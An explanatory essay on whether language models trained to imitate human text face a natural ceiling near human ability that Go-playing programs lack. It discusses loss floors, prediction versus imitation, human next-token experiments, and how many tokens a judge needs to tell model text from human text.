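# Does imitating human text have a natural ceiling that games such as Go lack?

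## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and can write by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which learn largely from text that people wrote. Some researchers conclude that these models have a natural ceiling near human ability. They reason that no text can be more human-like than human text, so a program that imitates people cannot improve further once its imitation is good. The usual contrast is with programs for the board game Go, which overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. If language models have such a ceiling and Go programs do not, a halt in the progress of language models would be little evidence about the limits of AI in general.

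### How a language model learns

Language models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and their basic training exercise is to guess the next token. *Process vs. Product*, an essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet, gives an example where the right next word is "Paris". The training procedure adjusts the model's connection weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "Paris" more likely and every other word less likely, then repeats this with other passages trillions of times. Each repetition needs a known right answer, and human text supplies one at every word because the next word is already on the page. The essay argues that the leading AI systems took this form more because of the supply of exercises than because of any special virtue of next-word prediction.

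The score in the exercise is the loss, a model's average surprise at the true next token. If the model gave that token probability $q$, the surprise is $-\ln q$, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and a token with probability one half costs 0.69 nats. Over a text of $N$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

No predictor can bring this to zero on human text, because people could often have gone on in several ways. The lowest loss that any predictor could reach is the loss floor. Write $p$ for the frequencies with which people really continue a text, and the expected loss splits into two parts:

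$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The floor, $H(p)$, depends only on the people. The second term, $D(p\,\|\,q)$, is the penalty for any mismatch between the model's probabilities and theirs, and it is zero only when the two agree exactly.

Suppose that 80 per cent of writers correctly complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and 20 per cent wrongly complete it with "Sydney". A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.50 nats, the lowest possible. A model that puts 99 per cent on "Canberra" and 1 per cent on "Sydney" would be right far more often, but its expected loss is higher, at 0.93 nats. Training on loss alone therefore pulls a model towards the 80–20 split, errors included. Imitation in the strict sense means producing outputs with the same probabilities as the people in the training data.

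Developers call this first stage pretraining and its result a base model. One unusually well-documented example is K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material, and this stage used most of the computing power. About 10 trillion tokens in the project's pretraining data were synthetic, meaning that software had generated or rewritten them. "Human text" is therefore an imprecise term for what some models imitate, although the programs that write synthetic text have usually learned from human text themselves.

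After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. People can supply the score. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, describes evaluators who give a model's outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A checkable reward is a score that a rule or a program computes, for example from a won game, a passed test or a verified proof. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses checkable rewards because every exercise in its set had an unambiguous programmatic test. This removed the need for a second model trained to judge answers, whose noise could have obscured the training signal.

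The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of ever larger pretraining to 2018–2023, when OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, developers have turned to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models.

### Go and self-play

Go is an East Asian strategy game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years away. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one. It beat the champion Ke Jie the next year.

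The method behind this jump was self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program improves by playing against itself. The rules of the game determine who won, and an algorithm then makes the moves that led to wins more likely in similar positions and the moves that led to losses less likely. The slightly stronger program plays both sides of the next game, so its opponent improves along with it and the games never become too easy. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, while AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, started with only the rules.

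Self-play raises the expected value of a reward $r$, with $r=1$ for a win and $r=0$ for a loss. This quantity does not include human moves, whereas the formula for a language model's loss includes the frequencies $p$ of human writers. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee illustrates the difference. Kahn recalls that the experts commenting on the game took it for a mistake, and it turned out to be a key to the win. A program trained only to reproduce the moves of professionals would have been unlikely to play it.

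### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training teaches language models to imitate human text.
2. The best possible imitation is indistinguishable from human text.
3. So the measured quality of language models flattens near human level.
4. Skill at Go has no such limit near human level.
5. So a plateau in language models shows the end of that scale, and no limit on AI in general.

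Premise 1 equates predicting people with imitating them, but some critics argue that predicting human text is harder than writing it. The premise also leaves out every later stage of training, so it matters whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning that imitation did not.

In premise 2, text is "indistinguishable" from human text when a stated judge cannot tell the two apart within a stated number of words. The judge and the length both matter because a hurried reader with one paragraph may miss differences that a statistician with a million words could detect. Testing the premise requires asking when a model's text meets this definition.

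The step to premise 3 has some mathematical support. If a model's probabilities equal those of the people it imitates, every average over its texts equals the same average over theirs, including the average grade of an essay and the average share of right answers. In the Australian example, the perfect imitator is right 80 per cent of the time, as often as the writers were. But this equality holds only for a perfect imitator whose text is drawn from the probabilities as learned, and only for the average of whoever would have written that text. It does not cover the best of those writers, or imperfect imitators such as the model that is right about Canberra 99 per cent of the time. Three questions bear on this step: how an imitator can outperform the people it imitates, whether models have produced mathematical results that no human text contained, and what "better than human" means for prose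 and advice.

Premise 4 concerns headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Testing it for Go means asking how far skill can rise above human play. The premise does not imply that skill at Go can increase forever, since Go is a finite game and perfect play exists.

In premise 5, a plateau is a period when measured performance stops rising even though models get more training or computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called chat a use that models have already saturated, and remarks like this make the premise tempting. Whether the premise is true depends on what a plateau in language models shows.

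### Published versions

The closest published statement of premises 1 to 3 is *On the future of language models*, which the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023. He argued that plain language models, with nothing added to them, tend towards roughly human ability as they grow, because they work by emulating what people write. He called it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-4 into the far-superhuman range. Human ability would not be an arbitrary point for a program that gets its ability by emulation. His argument therefore opposes a common view about AI, that human ability is an arbitrary point and a program that approaches it fast will go past it fast.

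His claim covers only base models. He named two techniques that could take a language model further: scaffolding, which is software that feeds a model prompts and acts on its answers, and finetuning, which adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance at a particular task. He thought either might lead to strong superintelligence. He also allowed that some other form of AI might make language models obsolete.

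The comparison with game-playing programs comes from *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do. Byrnes argues that the power of language models comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Imitation brings them far quickly but then leaves them under "a natural ceiling", which he identifies with existing human knowledge. AlphaZero, by contrast, started from nothing. It took a lot of work to get it to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far above human level. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to follow the same course.

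His ceiling is much higher than the mathematical one. Existing human knowledge is the pooled knowledge of everyone who ever wrote anything down, and a program that commanded all of it would know about more subjects than any single person. "Human level" in this debate can mean the level of the average writer, the best expert or all of this pooled knowledge, and an argument that establishes a ceiling at one of these levels does not establish it at the others.

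David Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make their own version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but say that in isolation it likely cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They reason that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside what people already know. By contrast, they describe AlphaZero's scalability with network size, experience and thinking time as "potentially unlimited". They acknowledge that games are closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and that the programs that mastered them did not carry over to open-ended problems in the world, which weakens the comparison. Silver has a commercial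 interest in this view, since he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which Kahn reports is pursuing a superintelligence that discovers knowledge for itself.

### Two conclusions from one ceiling

People draw two conclusions from this argument and often treat them as one. The first is a prediction that language models will stall near human level. The second is that if they do, it will mean little for AI in general.

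The conditional can be true even if language models never stall. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) defended it against writers who took the expected limits of large language models (LLMs) as proof that fears about AI were baseless. He answered that developers would build something else. In June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau". Chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since each version of Stockfish easily beats the last, yet a chess engine would stay at 50 per cent forever on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. The conditional also depends on why the stall happens. If language models stopped improving because of something that all AI depends on, such as the supply of computing power, the stall would be evidence about AI in general.

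The prediction also assumes, though none of the five premises says so, that developers train language models only on human text. If developers also train them on something else, language models can exceed the ceiling that premises 1 to 3 describe, even if imitation itself cannot. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments that applied both kinds of training to two language models from the Qwen2.5 family, which received some initial finetuning and then reinforcement learning at Go. The models started at about beginner level, passed a program that imitates medium-level players and then one that imitates top human players, and finished at a level comparable to professionals. Because that is still human level, the result shows that a language model can surpass an imitator of strong players, but not that it can surpass people.

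Some methods for language models are called self-play but work by imitation. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses one of them, SPIN, in which a model learns to tell its own earlier answers from those in a fixed set of demonstrations. In its simplest variant, SPIN only shrinks the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the demonstrators, so the demonstrators set the limit. AlphaZero surpassed human players because it had a score to raise, and playing against a copy of itself would not have been enough without one.

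Human ratings are a score, but Silver and Sutton argue that they usually still impose a ceiling, because a model cannot discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate. Human raters might well have marked AlphaGo's move 37 as a bad move. This ceiling should be somewhat higher than the ceiling from imitation, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

Checkable rewards have neither problem, and they are now an ordinary part of training. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, reinforcement learning covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and a verifier scored the outcomes. This took 4.7 days, a small part of the whole effort, so one can still argue from computing power that the model is mostly an imitator. But Cotton-Barratt was writing about models trained only to imitate, at the very end of the years when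 pretraining drove progress. Premises 1 to 3 do not imply that a model trained in both ways will stall.

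## Is predicting human text harder than writing it?

Premise 1, that training teaches language models to imitate human text, conflates predicting text with writing it. In pretraining, a model has to predict the token that actually came next, but when people later use it to write, any sensible token will do. A person can easily write a good sentence by completing "My first pet was a" with "tortoise", but a model would need information about that person to rate "tortoise" as more likely than "dog".

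Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in April 2023 that predicting all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than even its smartest writer has. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models), he reasoned that a predictor can need more intelligence than the writer whose next word it predicts.

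In several of his examples, a text gives the result of a calculation before its inputs. A web page may list the product of two primes and then the primes, or a hash and then the text it was made from. A hash function quickly scrambles any text into a short string of characters, but nobody knows a practical way to undo the scrambling. The results section of a scientific paper is hard to predict for a similar reason. Its writer only had to look at what happened in the laboratory, but a predictor has to foresee the result from the description of the method.

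Other examples concern the writer's mind. People may spend hours on a text that a model has to predict with a fixed number of computing steps for each token. People also make mistakes, and Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows somebody well enough to play that person, errors included. Predicting those errors correctly does not make her equally error-prone. His simplest case is a person making up nonsense words. A person can invent "mongo" without thought, but a mind that could give it a 20 per cent chance in advance, based on the earlier nonsense and the speaker's social media history, would be far beyond human. Yudkowsky did not claim that GPTs were at that level.

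He contrasted next-token prediction with the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one program learns to produce examples that a second program cannot tell from real ones. The first program could choose a plaintext, compute its hash and present the hash before the plaintext. But it would have to break the hash function to predict somebody else's plaintext from its hash.

### Factors before and after their product

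The primes example works even with small numbers. Take a list with lines such as "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and puts the product first. A reader who has seen only "8633 =" has to find the two primes, and the simplest method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each further prime until one divides evenly. That takes twenty-four attempts, ending with 89. The difference in difficulty between the two tasks grows quickly as the primes get longer.

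| Line | Single-digit multiplications to write it | Trial divisions to predict the factors |
|---|---|---|
| 8,633 = 89 × 97 | 4 | 24 |
| 988,027 = 991 × 997 | 9 | 167 |
| 9,998,000,099 = 99,989 × 99,991 | 25 | 9,591 |

Faster methods than trial division exist, but they too need a great deal of computation as the numbers grow. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260* (2026) that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored a 260-digit number in September 2026, a record for its series of challenge numbers. Lu used a known algorithm, and the work took the equivalent of about 4,900 days on one graphics processor. A computer can multiply the factors back together in a fraction of a second.

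The same gap appears in the loss. Suppose the writer picks two different primes at random from the 21 that have two digits. There are 210 possible pairs, so each line has an entropy of ln 210, or 5.35 nats, whether the factors or the product come first. If the factors come first, a predictor that can multiply has a loss of 5.35 nats on the factors and none on the product. If the product comes first, a predictor that can factor has the same total loss. A predictor that knows the 210 possible products but can't infer anything about the factors from them has a loss of 5.35 nats on the product and another 5.35 on the factors. The loss on the factors is above the loss floor, so training favors any change that reduces it.

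Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, ran nearly this experiment. They generated 100 million lines, each with two primes below 100,000 followed by their product, and trained one GPT-2-type network to read the lines forwards and another to read them backwards. In either direction, a perfect predictor would have an average loss of about 17.6 nats per line. The forward model's loss ended at 22.2 nats. It predicted the primes as well as possible, and the excess loss came from imperfect multiplication. The backward model, which read the product first, ended at about 30 nats. It extracted only 0.57 nats of information about the larger prime from the product, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question can provide. Once it had seen the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, since that takes only division.

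*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a short proof for the general case. A simple program can quickly generate texts that state a number and its prime factors by choosing random primes and multiplying them. But if a language model could efficiently compute the right next-token probabilities for these texts, anybody could factor a number by typing "The prime factors of" and the number, and letting the model continue. So if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, every language model fails on these texts once the numbers are long enough.

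The proof also implies that a language model that has to write the product first cannot produce such lines as well as a person, who can choose the primes privately beforehand. The model can't do this unless its developers let it write notes before it answers. The asymmetry in Yudkowsky's example is therefore between a person who can work in any order and a model that has to produce the text from left to right.

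### Whether a harder task makes a better thinker

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that the difficulty of predicting internet text does not stop at human intelligence. He objected to Yudkowsky's next claim, that the training task is harder than being a human, which Yudkowsky called "naked mathematical truth". Kulveit answered that human brains also predict, since part of their work is to anticipate sensory input. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. He gave the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required a human brain to model the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. Kulveit thinks people and GPTs both face tasks without an upper limit, but differ in the data they have to predict, how they are built and the resources available to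 them.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was comparing the task with the level people actually reach, and he confirmed this. Read that way, the claim is correct, but it is also true of almost any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. It refutes the belief that training must stop rewarding improvement at human level, but doesn't show that any particular network will get that far. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong made the related objection that the post argues that the training task is a prediction task, which few would deny, and then concludes that GPTs themselves are predictors, which needs a separate argument.

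Another commenter illustrated the problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which could be harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the games, so we cannot infer how able an ordinary player is from the difficulty of perfect play. The backward model of Papadopoulos and colleagues also fell short of a perfect score. An ordinary program could have factored its ten-digit numbers in a moment, which would have cut the loss by more than 8 nats a line, but the model did not learn the method in training.

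Kulveit also argued that a network with limited resources will use them where they reduce the loss most. Suppose that one token in a thousand reports a scientific result, and that brilliant insight would cut the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss would fall by only 0.002 nats, and the network might reduce it more by learning another million proper names. Scientific insight would become worth learning only after the network had used up the improvements that take fewer resources.

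He applied the same reasoning to errors. Some errors are random, and no reasonable amount of study would make them predictable. Others are systematic, and the easiest way to predict them is often to repeat the process that caused them. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write that 52 − 17 = 45. A model can predict this by using the same faulty method, which takes no more intelligence than the child has. The actress comparison is stronger when a model has to predict the homework of a whole class. The model then has to be able to use both the correct method and the faulty ones, and to infer from earlier answers which child's work it is predicting.

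Training also requires partial progress to lower the loss, because a network learns through small adjustments. With a good hash function, a nearly correct guess lowers the loss no more than a wrong one, so a network that can't break the function does best to ignore it. With much other text, partial progress does help. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) describes doctors who write case histories of a new disease that they don't understand. They record that patients who have farmed bats arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. A model trained to predict the next line of each history can begin by learning that coughs and fevers go together, then improve gradually towards a theory of the disease that the doctors never had.

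Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a historical example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that has read only texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but training would strengthen any part of the AI that found them.

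Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but they found little sign in tests that it relied on Newton's mechanics. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this in a note, as evidence that present models may not yet learn the laws behind what they predict.

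Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the model's design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, two neighbouring positions were therefore as unrelated as two random words. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model's map of space was still imprecise. They instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training examples so that the model could handle its own small errors. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done with Brahe's data. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent gravitational forces, as Newton had.

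All these networks predicted the next position, but what they learned depended on how the researchers had built them. This supports Kulveit's point that architecture matters. It also partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since even a network that only fits ellipses has found a pattern that Brahe missed.

### Predictors and simulators

Yudkowsky ends his post by saying that GPTs are not simulators either. He appears to be referring to *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which Scott Alexander summarised on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Earlier writers on AI safety had expected advanced AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that a language model instead simulates how a text would continue, much as the laws of physics determine how a physical system continues, and can play any character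 who might appear in the text.

On the simulator view, a model can have more ability than any character it plays. Alexander retells janus's story of a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, the model gave a smart answer. It had been capable of this the first time, but its first answer reflected the kind of text the model inferred it was continuing. The distinction between model and character matters for the ceiling because readers see only the characters, which come from the training text.

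Yudkowsky doubts that the model works by becoming like the person it predicts. People don't predict how a flint handaxe will chip by behaving like a handaxe. Likewise, he thinks, most of the work in predicting "mongo" is figuring out exactly who is talking. Evidence from inside the networks suggests that they can at least do familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander describes how Anthropic researchers studied the way Claude predicts the end of a line of text. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating such curves. Alexander adds that human brains, which also learn by prediction, may well use equally strange methods, and that nobody experiences their own arithmetic as a prediction exercise.

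A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed testing the two pictures by comparing a model's direct predictions of how news stories turn out with the predictions it reaches by predicting the words of a person who reasons step by step. If the step-by-step method forecasts better, some of the model's useful ability comes from copying human reasoning. If the direct method forecasts better, the model has learned things about the world that its imitation of human reasoning leaves out. The commenter expected each method to do better in some cases. The copied steps matter most for the question of a ceiling, because a model that relies on them follows a human method, although it might still carry out that method faster or with fewer mistakes.

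### People against small models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on the task that language models are trained to do. Players on a website worked through a random stretch of web text, guessing the single most likely next token at each point and then seeing the true one. Sixty people took part, for $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory and the others came from a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent of them right. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, got 56 per cent on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many connection weights as GPT-3, scored higher than every player. Practice seemed to make little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and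 32 per cent.

Part of the gap came from the tokens. The vocabulary has about 50,000, including many fragments of words, and the players had not studied it. The researchers had already left out the 6.3 per cent of cases where the right answer was an invisible or broken character that players could not enter. When they kept only whole-word tokens, 62 per cent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this change was due to removing awkward tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. Memorisation was probably not a factor, since similar models scored almost the same on passages from their training data as on unseen ones.

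Naming the most likely token is simpler than the task models train on, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of options. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants compared two at a time. They read a prompt, saw the true next token beside one that the model GPT-2-small had generated, and judged how likely each was on an eleven-step scale from 1 to 99 per cent.

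With enough of these comparisons, the researchers could calculate the probability that a person gives to the true token. Suppose a language has only three tokens, and someone thinks the true one is twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. That person must give the true token a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 per cent. For the real vocabulary, the researchers sampled a few likely alternatives and weighted the answers to account for the tokens they had not asked about.

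In the 1,640 comparisons, people did worse than GPT-2-small. This result is weaker than the first because the method treated all participants as if they shared one set of probabilities, it covered only 120 cases, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. It also penalised people heavily for being bad at stating exact probabilities, which is different from being bad at language. After extra analysis during peer review, one of the researchers thought the original results were slightly overstated and was less sure about GPT-2-small, but remained confident that even the smallest models in practical use beat people easily.

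Critics questioned whether these results were "superhuman". One noted that AlphaGo beat the best players from a large population, who had trained for years, while the people in this experiment had a few hours' practice at an unfamiliar game. Another imagined a robot that learns tennis by emulating human players. Most people would say it had reached human level only when it played as well as a person, even if it could predict an expert's next muscle movement long before then. By that standard, the language models of the time were still below human level because they could not keep a long text coherent. A defender of the experiment replied that if the task is to produce whatever one particular person would write, nothing can do it better than that person. Premise 2 relies on a standard of this kind, so the ceiling it describes comes partly from how it defines the task.

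A model can be better than people at predicting text and worse at writing it because, as Shlegeris and colleagues explain, a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and sometimes needs more knowledge than one person could remember. Suppose people continue "She made a cup of" with "tea" 60 per cent of the time, "coffee" 30 per cent and "cocoa" 10 per cent. A fluent writer who thinks almost only of tea, and gives it 98 per cent with 1 per cent for each of the others, has an expected loss of 1.85 nats. A model that gives the three words probabilities in the right proportions, but puts 5 per cent of its total probability on absurd words such as "gravel", has an expected loss of 0.95 nats. But in a text with 200 such choices, the model will write about ten absurd words and the fluent writer none.

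Sampling at a low temperature removes many of these slips, but it does not give a weak model the coherence or understanding it lacks. GPT-2 could therefore rival or beat people at the training task years before any language model could reason well. If premise 1 means that prediction stops improving at human level, these measurements refute it. They also show that better prediction is not proof of better thinking.

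### From predicting people to outthinking them

In mid-2025 a LessWrong user called Nition argued that language models would plateau at a relatively human level of thinking because they predict what a human would say. Nition expected them to have broader knowledge than any person, but intelligence not far above the human level and creativity perhaps below it. When another user pointed to Yudkowsky's post, Nition accepted that predicting what a particular person will say can take more intelligence than that person has, but doubted that this would let a model exceed human-level thinking. Nition thought a language model could predict the next word of a newly discovered intelligent alien species only if the aliens thought very much as people do, in a different language. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts human text could predict what a human thinks a superintelligence would say, but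 never what a superintelligence would really say.

The alien test is a poor test of intelligence, because even the best human linguist would fail it without alien text to learn from. Nition's point about output is stronger. Even if a perfect predictor has abilities that no person has, it uses them to produce the text a person would have written. If it is asked to write as a superintelligence, it imitates the superintelligences in human fiction and speculation. In janus's story, asking for a super-smart answer did help, but it may only have moved the model from a careless human answer to a careful one. To get more than this from a model, developers need a way to use its abilities other than asking for the most likely human text.

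A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay argued that if the same kind of network is trained on a weather station's readings, its accuracy at predicting the next reading will have little to do with how well people can predict it. This also applies to web server access logs and DNA sequences. Next-token prediction as a method therefore has no ceiling at human level, and any such ceiling must come from the text.

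Some human text, like the weather readings, records facts that human thinking did not determine. Examples include Brahe's journal, the doctors' case histories and the results section of a paper. A model that predicts such text better than any person could has learned something about planets, diseases or chemistry that its human sources may not have known. News is similar, and AI has become good at predicting it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports meeting a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. It is unclear how much of that skill comes from predicting human text rather than later training.

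The weather comparison gives less support to the claim that such a model would reason better in general. A network that predicts the weather very well may be able to do nothing else, and most of what people write is closer to conversation or argument than to a table of measurements. A model that predicts that kind of text better has mainly learned more about people. A perfect predictor of texts from 1601 would therefore seem more or less capable depending on the prompt. It would place Mars more accurately than any astronomer of the time could have calculated if it were continuing Brahe's journal, but it would give the wrong theory if it were continuing an essay from that year on why the planets move.

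## When is a model's text indistinguishable from a human's?

Premise 2 is that the best possible imitation is indistinguishable from human text. This is true by definition if the imitation is perfect, because a judge can only guess between two sources that produce every text with the same probability. Every real model is imperfect, so it is more useful to ask how much text a judge must read to notice the difference. We can estimate this from the model's loss if we know the floor, which is the lowest loss any model could reach.

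### Estimating the loss floor

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) gave the first estimates of how predictable English text is to a human reader. Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a twenty-seventh letter, and to keep guessing each letter until they got it right. In one sample of 102 characters, the person got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second, and only 8 characters took more than five guesses.

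The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order and could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list is far more predictable than the letters. Its entropy in this sample is about 1.4 bits per character, compared with 4.75 bits if all 27 characters were equally likely. A bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss, or 0.69 nats.

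Shannon estimated the entropy of literary English at roughly one bit per letter, based on experiments in which people guessed the next letter after seeing up to 100 preceding letters. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give his bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. They add that a 1978 experiment, in which people gambled on the next letter, lowered the upper bound to 1.25.

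The upper bound on the entropy of text is much more secure than the lower one. The entropy can be no higher than the loss of any predictor, however bad, but failing to predict something does not show that it is unpredictable. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Yuxi Liu, 2024) gives the example of the digits of π from some enormously distant decimal place onwards, which look random to anyone who doesn't know where they come from but have zero entropy. Shannon's lower bound holds only if the guesser is an ideal predictor, and people are so far from ideal that even small language models beat them at guessing the next token.

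Language models offer another way to estimate the floor. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of connection weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave $E$, the loss that an infinitely large model with infinite data would have. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it. The fitted value of $E$ was 1.69 nats per token. Liu counted about 4.5 characters per token, so this is 0.54 bits per character, slightly below Shannon's lower bound. Most of the other estimates Liu collected are closer to 0.8, but nearly all of them are upper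 bounds.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. They got a floor of 1.82 nats, or 0.58 bits per character, with a standard error of 0.03 nats. The original estimate differed because that team's software had averaged the errors of the fit instead of summing them, which made it stop searching too early. One of the original team's lead authors has confirmed this.

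### How many tokens a judge needs

Whatever the floor is, the expected loss above it is the divergence of the model's probabilities $q$ from the people's probabilities $p$, which is $\sum p \ln (p/q)$. This is also the average evidence that a judge trying to tell the two apart gets from each token.

Imagine a judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge starts at even odds. Each token $x$ multiplies the odds in favour of a person by $p(x)/q(x)$, so it adds $\ln (p(x)/q(x))$ to their logarithm. If a person is writing, the average addition per token is the divergence, which equals the gap between the model's loss and the floor. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the additions have to come to $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The judge therefore needs about

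$$T \approx \frac{\ln 10}{L - E}$$

tokens. If the model is writing, the odds drift the other way, at nearly the same rate when the model is close to human.

Liu estimates the gap for GPT-4 at 0.14 nats, using the Chinchilla law and an estimate of the model's training compute. An ideal judge would then need about 16 tokens, or some 14 words, to tell the model's text from a human's. This figure is an average, because the log-odds fluctuate as the judge reads. The judge would recognize some texts as the model's within the first sentence but would need a page for others.

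Human readers don't know exact word frequencies, such as how much more often GPT-4 begins a sentence with "my" than people do, so they need more text than an ideal judge would. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, account for this with a slowdown factor. They assume that a human judge updates in the same direction as the ideal judge after every token, but only by a fixed fraction as much. If the human is ten times slower, a gap of 0.14 nats takes the human about 160 tokens to detect and the ideal judge about 16. Halving the gap to 0.07 nats doubles these figures to about 330 and 33.

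Suppose a judge reads a series of independent answers to the question about Australia's capital, either all from people, who are right 80 per cent of the time, or all from the model, which is right 99 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.43 nats. A single "Sydney" multiplies the odds of a human source by 20. If the judge starts at even odds, eleven "Canberras" in a row bring them to about 10 to 1 in favour of the model, because people would probably have made a mistake by then.

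Nobody has measured the slowdown factor carefully. Liu made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a program. Players were right in 60 to 70 per cent of trials, after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens from their partner. That is 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. If an ideal judge would have got 0.14, the players were 5 to 14 times slower than that judge. However, the game used several models, and Liu had an estimate of computing power only for GPT-4.

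### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach uses the formula to forecast progress in AI. For a task such as writing scientific papers, they ask how much of a model's output a trained judge would need to see, on average, to tell it reliably from an expert's. They call this length the model's "k-performance", and if it is longer than the output the task requires, they conclude that the model can do the task. The Chinchilla law then gives the computing power needed to narrow the gap enough to reach that length.

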